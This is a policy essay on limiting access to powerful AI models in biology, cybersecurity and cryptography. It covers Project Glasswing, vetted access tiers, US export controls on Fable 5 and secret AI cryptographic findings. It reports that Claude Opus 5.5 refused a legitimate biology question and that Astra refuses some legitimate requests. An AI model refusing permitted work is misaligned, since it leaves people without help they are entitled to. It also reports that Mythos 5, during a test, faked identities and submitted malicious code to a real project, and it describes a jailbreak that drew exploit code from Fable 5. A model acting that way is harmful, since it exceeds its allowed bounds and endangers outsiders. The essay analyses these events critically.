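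Safeguards on closed models reduce risk only where open models are less capable. In September, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) asked six models the same question about a treatment that removes human cells from a patient's sample so that a laboratory can look for the cause of an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the other five models, four of them open-weight, answered. Joshua Quick, the molecular biologist who wrote the question, gave the best two open models 85%, one of which answered for five cents, and Anthropic's older Opus 5 75%. One question with one judge can't rank the models, but it shows that a refusal achieves little when anyone can get a good answer elsewhere.

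Staff at the developer may have more freedom than outside scientists do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results that the company obtained partly with its Mythos models, at a time when it blocked such research for users of its most capable model. Howard feared this kind of gap between people inside an AI company and everyone else.

No classifier can fully separate legitimate requests from malicious ones, because an honest scientist and a dangerous one may ask the same question. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that a system that judges requests only by their content will refuse some legitimate users and help some malicious ones, however strict it is. He proposes asking users of sensitive material to prove who they are and where they work. This would reduce unnecessary refusals, but he acknowledges that it would also intrude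 on privacy and leave some people without access.

### GPT-Rosalind and vetted access for biodefence

OpenAI adopted this approach in 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. Companies that want to use it go through a review, and public-health teams have to show a legitimate purpose. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI extended access to selected government bodies in the United States and allied countries. It also offered free use to developers of defensive tools, who can apply from any country.

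Among the first partners, Fourth Eon Biosecurity wanted to improve the screening of DNA orders, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wanted to find promising treatments for new threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, was working on several diseases, including an outbreak of Ebola. These are sensible uses of a head start, though the partners were describing what they hoped to do.

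Anthropic's similar scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives approved professionals less restricted versions of its models. In August 2026 the company had only just enrolled the first participants in its access programme for the Mythos models, according to *Expanding support for scientists*.

Vetting works best against amateurs without an institution, the people the 2025 safeguards were designed to stop. But the five worrying cases of biological research with Claude that Anthropic published in September 2026 all involved working scientists. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company found about 35 research projects of possible concern in 30 days. Some users had hidden their location or purpose. Anthropic could not tell whether any of the users meant harm, so the cases are not evidence of 35 weapons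 projects. But they show that a job in a laboratory is poor proof of good intentions, as the anthrax letters had already suggested.

A vetted list can also exclude people who urgently need access. When an epidemic starts, new people have to respond to it, often in countries whose laboratories have no connection with an American AI company. If approval takes two months, a health ministry that applies on the first day of an outbreak won't get the model until the disease has had two months to spread. Developers could reduce this problem by approving public-health laboratories in advance.

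Outsiders also struggle to judge whether the restrictions are too strict or too loose. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, although it gave outside testers a nearly final version to check for some other dangers.

### Why a vaccine takes longer than a patch

A head start is useful only if defenders can finish something before it ends. Landolt and colleagues' estimates suggest that a software company can usually write a patch and get it to users within months, and copying the patch costs almost nothing. A vaccine manufacturer has to show that its vaccine is safe and effective, then make a dose for every person.

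Moderna had a design for its COVID-19 vaccine three days after the virus's genetic sequence appeared, so an AI model that designed it instantly would have saved three days. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December 2020, 343 days after the sequence appeared. In the meantime, the company made doses, tested them on small groups and then gave the vaccine or a placebo to about 30,000 volunteers. It had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease before it could compare the two groups.

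Even this was exceptionally fast, because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years. Many vaccines have taken a decade or more. CEPI wants to have vaccines ready within 100 days of finding a new threat, but a very contagious virus could spread around the world in that time, and producing and distributing the doses would take longer still. AI could contribute most before an outbreak, for example by helping scientists prepare and test vaccines against whole families of viruses.

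A developer who restricts a model with dangerous biological abilities therefore has to do so for longer than with a hacking model, or use the time to strengthen defences that don't depend on a new medicine.

DNA screening is one such defence. It is software that runs at a limited number of companies, so an update can reach them quickly and protect people who have never heard of it, without injections or a clinical trial. It can also stop a dangerous order whether the design came from a closed model, an open one or a human expert.

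This protection depends on DNA companies screening their orders. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still pointed to gaps in US DNA screening in September 2026. Fixing these gaps would fit Howard's proposal to secure the machines that print DNA, but it would help just as much if AI models stayed closed. It would also reduce the danger from models such as Evo 2 that nobody can withdraw.

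## Claude Mythos: early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted to give software defenders a head start.

### The same skill for attack and repair

Many software flaws are simple oversights. For example, a programmer may forget to check the length of a message, which lets someone send one long enough to overwrite part of the computer's memory. Engineers and thieves look for such flaws in the same way, by reading the code and asking what it would do with unexpected input. A thief who finds one writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to crash the machine or take it over. An engineer writes a patch to fix the flaw, but often writes an exploit too, to prove that the flaw is real and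 show how urgent it is.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. Developers therefore can't easily build a model that programs well without also giving it that ability. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

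In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine these into complete attacks, and less by its ability to find flaws. The model linked several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take full control of the machine.

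### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its early-access programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. Its 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use and donated $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

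The aim was to let these defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar model. On the day of the announcement, the independent developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary to him. A small group of outsiders gained access to the model that same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

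On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total with access to Claude Mythos to about 200. Many of the new partners work in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) mentions a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on a typical new partner could affect more than 100 million people. It also predicts that many other AI companies will have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will eventually need the best tools.

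### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its first progress report, published on 22 May and also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), shows that few of the suspected flaws had been fixed.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected, of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 |
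| Real, out of those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical, out of those checked | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched, out of those reported | 75 |

Of the flaws checked, about 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. The 530 reports include some unchecked ones, because certain maintainers had asked to receive everything at once. About 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic pointed out that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that some fix flaws without announcing it.

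Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has compared Anthropic's claims with its public records since April. Anthropic keeps a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual findings. Near the five-month mark, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the two gave different counts of patched flaws. The gap between the dashboard (Anthropic (2026)) and the ledger was wider in November.

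| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | 202 | 217 |

The ledger omits some details of a finding until the repair deadline has passed, which may explain part of the difference. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the lower count and calls the result "a staggering failure". The dashboard figure is nearly three times as high, but still only about 12% of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by then.

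The quality of the findings is also in dispute. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix. Among the flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe a vulnerability and six were real but minor. One project can't establish the model's error rate, but every false report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

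The partners' own results look far larger but are harder to check. In October, Anthropic said the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of some partners and counts flaws found, whether or not they were fixed.

### What slow repair does to the value of waiting

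After the model flags a possible flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else. Anthropic found that this took two weeks on average for a serious flaw, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. By early October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 suspected flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000.

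Users also have to install the patch. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* (2026) summarises a yearly study of data breaches by the telecommunications company Verizon. The median time to patch was 43 days. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those already used in attacks, down from 38% a year earlier.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning service based on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, including minor ones. Open-source projects patched 75 serious flaws at about the same time. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update, three times the previous record from June (CyberScoop, 2026). The number of people available to make repairs seems to have limited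 progress in these months more than the quality of the AI did.

Suppose a group of volunteers can repair ten flaws a month, and a new model finds 100 a month in their software. After six months they have repaired 60 flaws, and 540 known ones remain. If the developer delays the model's public release for another six months, they can repair 60 more. They could have repaired all 120 in the first six months if someone had paid for enough help to double their pace. When repair is the bottleneck, extra help does as much for defenders as a longer head start, without delaying public access to the model.

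Slow repair is also a reason to delay the model's public release, because it leaves more flaws open to attack on release day. The head start still has value if maintainers deal with the most dangerous flaws first. In Gans's model, a bank repairs more when it has to pay for break-ins, but volunteers who give their software away have no such incentive and often no budget. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. The fund provides Claude credits, which can be used to help write and test patches but not to pay maintainers to review them.

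The backlog is itself a risk, since anyone who stole Anthropic's list would have thousands of unrepaired flaws to choose from. Anthropic therefore publishes only a hash of each finding at first. A hash is a code computed from the full description, and nobody can practically recover the description from it. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company has not changed the text. This proves what Anthropic knew without helping attackers, but outsiders must still trust Anthropic about how important the unpublished flaws are.

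### Two objections to the restriction

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the belief that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models "just not true" and says the lack of detail amounts to asking for trust. His later essay, *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, attributes much of the difference to the "harness", the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and divides up its work. A company in Prague reproduced the few Anthropic results that outsiders could check, using a smaller and cheaper model with a better harness.

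Other evidence gives this some support. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that weaker models in purpose-built systems have outperformed stronger ones. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only slightly below Mythos Preview.

But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "a step up over previous frontier models", and the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that it could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself. The Prague result is weaker than it sounds, because repeating a discovery is easier than making one, and finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Mythos Preview seems to have been a real advance, mainly in building exploits, but with a short lead.

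If Schneier is right, the restriction helped less than Anthropic hoped, but it also did less harm to the defenders it left out, who could get similar results with other models. He also thinks the announcement encouraged imitation. Once people knew that such results were possible, open-source developers hurried to build harnesses to get them from other models.

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, objects on different grounds. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he wants AI companies to offer their strongest hacking abilities widely through closed models, with monitoring and a fast response to abuse. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. He expects serious attackers to avoid monitored services and use open models, which are only a few months behind, so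 restriction would mostly hold back honest users.

Saxe probably underestimates how often attackers use closed models. The hacker in Addis Ababa used one, and Anthropic has reported that attackers used Claude to break into systems and steal data (The Hacker News, *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims*, 2026). In May, Anthropic responded to proposals like Saxe's by saying that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model.

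His argument is strongest for organisations that can repair their own code, since early access helped Mozilla and would presumably have helped many firms outside the programme. It is weaker for open-source projects run by volunteers. If thousands more people had run Mythos Preview on the same projects in April, the maintainers would have received many more reports but could not have written patches any faster.

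### Attacks since April

Reported attacks involving AI have risen. The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI reportedly carried out some of the attack in 79 of the 177, compared with 13 of the 80 in 2025.

Some of the new cases involve very little human work. One criminal used a team of AI agents to steal thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours (The Hacker News, 2026, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*). In November, Google attributed what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system exploited flaws for which patches already existed (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*), so the attackers did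 not need a model that could discover new flaws, and installing the patches would have blocked those exploits.

ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, kept spreading after its removal from the code-sharing site GitHub. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. The researchers counted internet addresses, so the number of users may be lower.

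Data on the flaws attackers exploit are less alarming. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period, compared with 1.9% a year earlier. But the percentage can fall just because people publish more flaws, and half of the period came before Project Glasswing. Attackers also exploited flaws sooner, an average of 80 days after publication, down from 120 in 2025.

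By November, Garrity had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had used two of them. Attackers use 1.4% of published flaws in general, so one would expect about six. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time, as the project intended, or that attackers had not yet tried the recent ones.

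These figures can't show whether restricting Mythos Preview reduced harm. The incident database counts published reports, and security companies have had good reason to look harder for AI in 2026. Only 119 of its 289 entries since 2023 name the model involved. An attack that never happened because Mozilla had fixed the flaw leaves no record. The data can rule out a visible catastrophe, but nobody can observe the same months with the model open to everyone, so nobody can separate the effect of the restriction from other changes.

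### An accident among approved users

One of the most serious known incidents with a Mythos model happened while an approved user was using it in a safety test, not through the criminal misuse that Anthropic had feared.

In July, AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub. AISI said that no harm resulted. The break-in at Hugging Face that month also came from tests, which OpenAI was running on its own models.

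Vetting the users could not have prevented either incident, because nobody involved had bad intentions. People who favour restriction can reply that a small group of testers found the problem before millions of people had the full model. But these testers had given a very capable agent a route to the outside world, which put outsiders at risk without their consent. Early access reduces the number of people who might misuse a model, but the first users also need a secure place to test it.

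### How the practice spread

Anthropic wrote on 2 June that no developer it knew of had safeguards both strong and precise enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the Mythos model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Fable 5 blocked dual-use security work. Anthropic had chosen strong safeguards over precise ones, as it did with biology. Most people gained a better general model, but security staff did not get the security capabilities they needed. A US government order interrupted access within days.

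In August, the company also widened access by letting customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code and get a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers could not give the model instructions, so they had little chance of getting it to write an exploit. This arrangement works well for routine repairs but not for investigators who need to ask unexpected questions.

Other companies adopted similar restrictions. In July, Google limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised security model, to governments and trusted partners (TechRepublic, *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*, 2026). At the end of September, it withheld its most powerful general model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

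On 1 September, OpenAI said that only a small group, including the US government and operators of critical infrastructure, would get the full hacking abilities of its coming model Astra. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that could, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI acknowledged that it might also refuse legitimate ones. OpenAI had delayed the release by some weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which it had not noticed for a week.

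In October, Anthropic replaced its single list of approved users with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to test them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
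| Specialized | The same for critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

In April, access was mostly for large institutions. Now an independent researcher or a volunteer maintainer can join the first tier with a passport or other photo ID. In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards stopped all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users in the Defense tier. They stopped none for users in the Red Team tier, where the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

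Almost all the protection in the upper tiers therefore depends on choosing the right people and keeping their accounts secure. Anthropic requires background checks and logins that are hard to steal, and it can withdraw access at any time. But the tiers can only deny attackers abilities that open models still lack, and by December Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5.

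## Who decides on access: US controls and secret cryptographic findings in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to defenders it chose itself. From June, the US government also decided who could use the strongest models. The months that followed offer the best evidence so far on whether restricting AI concentrates power, as Howard warned it would.

### From a voluntary review to a compulsory withdrawal

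On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, decides which models are good enough at hacking to qualify. The tests are classified. Developers can give the government a qualifying model up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and officials help choose those partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. The order ruled out compulsory licensing and created no new right to challenge a decision in court.

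Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power. It sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals from using two versions of one model without a licence. Anthropic had released both versions on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected defenders. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

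The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic, had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

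Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but at least one outsider agreed with it. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those other public models already pose. On the public evidence, this jailbreak added almost no risk. Officials may have had other evidence that they did not publish.

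The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated access to an AI model as an export. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had held that using cloud software from abroad was not an export. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but the ban applied to citizens of every other country too.

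On 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 approved customers at the administration's request. It expected a wider release within weeks and said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

The department withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.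 *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

### Who chose, and who could object

| Decision in June 2026 | Who made it | Criteria known to the public | Known way to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Risk that foreign military intelligence would get them | A lawsuit |
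| Restore Mythos 5 to some users | Commerce Department | "Trusted partners" in critical infrastructure | None |
| Limit GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers | OpenAI, at the administration's request | None beyond being a trusted partner | None |
| Restore both Anthropic models | Commerce Department | A new evaluation of the same risk | Not needed |

Very few people took part in the first decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes how a secret letter, sent without warning, withdrew a technology worldwide. The letter was not public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

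The Commerce Department often sends private letters of this kind to companies that export chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* finds the method familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented. A private letter about one shipment of chips affects a buyer and a seller, whereas Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, who had no way of knowing what Anthropic would have to change to restore access.

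One customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The government withdrew the controls a week later. A restriction that lasts only 18 days does less harm, but it can easily end before a judge rules on it, which makes the decision harder to review. Legion might have struggled even in a longer case, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 756.3 Judicial review of agency action* allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge alone, leaving the plaintiff unable to answer it.

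Clearer criteria would have helped. Anthropic and several partners have since started drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion if Anthropic's results are right. With a public scale, outsiders could also check whether officials treated every company alike.

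### Abuse of power, demonstrated and feared

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that access limits leave control with a few companies and US agencies. It warns that officials could use safety rules to discipline a company they dislike. It also says the June ban showed other countries how suddenly the United States could cut them off, which gives them a reason to adopt Chinese models. Meanwhile, the administration was proposing to cut $700 million from the budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks.

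Limits can also serve a company's commercial interests. At launch, Fable 5 switched suspicious requests to a weaker model and notified the user unless the request looked like distillation, in which someone trains another model on its answers. Researchers accused Anthropic of misleading users and holding back open-source work. The company apologised and made the switch visible two days after the launch. There is a safety reason to prevent distillation, because the copy may have no safeguards, but preventing it also protects Anthropic from cheaper competitors, and users could not question the motive while the switch was hidden.

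Defenders of restriction can reply that someone has to decide who gets a dangerous capability. If the government doesn't, the developer decides alone, and voters cannot remove the head of an AI company. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. The June limits were also brief, and the one on Fable 5 left Anthropic's older models available.

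But officials can repeat a brief limit with every new model. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the process to "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei considers the government's approach sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether the administration had good reasons for rejecting those models, or whether any company gave something in return for approval.

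There are already public examples of concentrated power being misused. The US government cut off a product used around the world, based on evidence that looks weak, without explaining why. Anthropic secretly gave some paying users worse answers. Neither was a catastrophe, and both ended within weeks, partly because journalists, researchers and customers found out and complained.

Nobody has shown that the government acted to punish Anthropic. The suspicion has some basis, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. But the administration also limited OpenAI's model that month. It asked OpenAI but ordered Anthropic, and this difference could reflect either hostility or the fact that Anthropic had already released its model. No public evidence shows that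 approved customers used their early access to harm competitors.

Restricting public access does not prevent risky use inside the companies, such as the OpenAI tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. A review that covers only release to customers would come too late to stop that kind of accident.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

The dispute in June was about access to a product. In December, a similar one began over knowledge that AI had produced.

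Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, for example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the result in any useful time. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, but people trust RSA because mathematicians have looked for one for decades without success.

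A weakness in the mathematics is much harder to repair than the software flaws that Mythos found. A patch corrects one program, whereas a weak encryption method has to be replaced in every browser, server and payment terminal that uses it. Governments were already planning to replace RSA, because a large quantum computer could break it if anyone built one. The US standards agency, NIST, has approved replacement methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, that rely on different mathematics.

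On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new methods by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems sooner. The faster schedule shows their concern more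 convincingly than the statement's reassuring words do, because it will require money and staff time.

The companies have not disclosed which encryption methods are affected, which models were involved, or how and exactly when they made the discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that outsiders do not know whether the findings break any encryption or only weaken the assumptions behind it. Without these details, people spread rumours that RSA had collapsed and that banks were days or weeks from disaster. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

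Anthropic added to the confusion by publishing a separate result on possible theoretical weaknesses in two of the post-quantum methods. The companies say this result is unrelated to the secret findings, and the NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM, one of the two methods. Any cryptographer can check the published result, but the public has to take the word of two companies and an intelligence agency about the secret findings.

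The warning was useful even without the details. Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption after it, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Defenders already had a replacement, so they could start switching to it without knowing how the attack worked. Scientists who wanted to check the botulinum finding could not do so without the withheld details.

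### The reported pause

News organisations soon reported that the government wanted to control the research as well as the results. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) lists their reports in order. The Information first reported that OpenAI had paused some of its work on code-breaking. The New York Times then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused work at the NSA's request. On 6 December, Reuters added that Google had also paused. Its two anonymous sources said the pause began in October at Anthropic and in November at Google.

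The same sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering stricter rules. People in AI companies might need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency might see any significant finding first. Ordinary customers would also have less freedom to use AI to search for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

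VandeHei reports that the companies told officials they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. It was unclear whether every company had agreed to pause, or on what terms, and the joint statement did not mention a pause. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

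Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, opposes slowing legitimate research because adversaries could still make the same discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic cite her argument in their statement and add that people come to trust encryption when repeated attempts to break it fail. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The US government tried to restrict advanced encryption programs in the 1990s and failed.

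Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more sympathetic to the government. He said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". A pause also has an advantage over secrecy because spies cannot steal a discovery that nobody has made.

But one of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working during those two months, the pause would erase about two-thirds of the American lead. Clearance rules would also exclude many of the foreign specialists who work for American companies. Some could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

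Goldwasser's argument is stronger against stopping research than against keeping a particular result secret for a while. A company can keep looking for weaknesses, tell the people who have to replace the affected systems, and delay publishing the method. This is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to do. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) reports that both companies are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

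### How long two discoveries can stay secret

Cryptographers have kept a major discovery secret before. In 1974, an IBM team designing the DES cipher found a powerful new way to attack such ciphers. The NSA already knew about the attack, and the team kept it secret for national security. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. The secrecy did little harm to DES users, because IBM had designed the cipher to resist the attack before releasing it.

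Neither condition holds now. The affected methods are already in use, and finding a weakness no longer requires one of the few people in the world with the right training. Two companies independently found weaknesses within a few months of each other, which would be a remarkable coincidence if such discoveries were extremely difficult.

Other groups can quickly discover a weakness that one group has kept secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the other groups with a sufficiently capable model has an independent 10% chance per month of finding it. The chance that none of them has found it is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of groups times the number of months.

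| Other capable groups | Still secret after 6 months | Still secret after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 28% |
| 3 | 15% | 2% |
| 5 | 4% | 0.2% |

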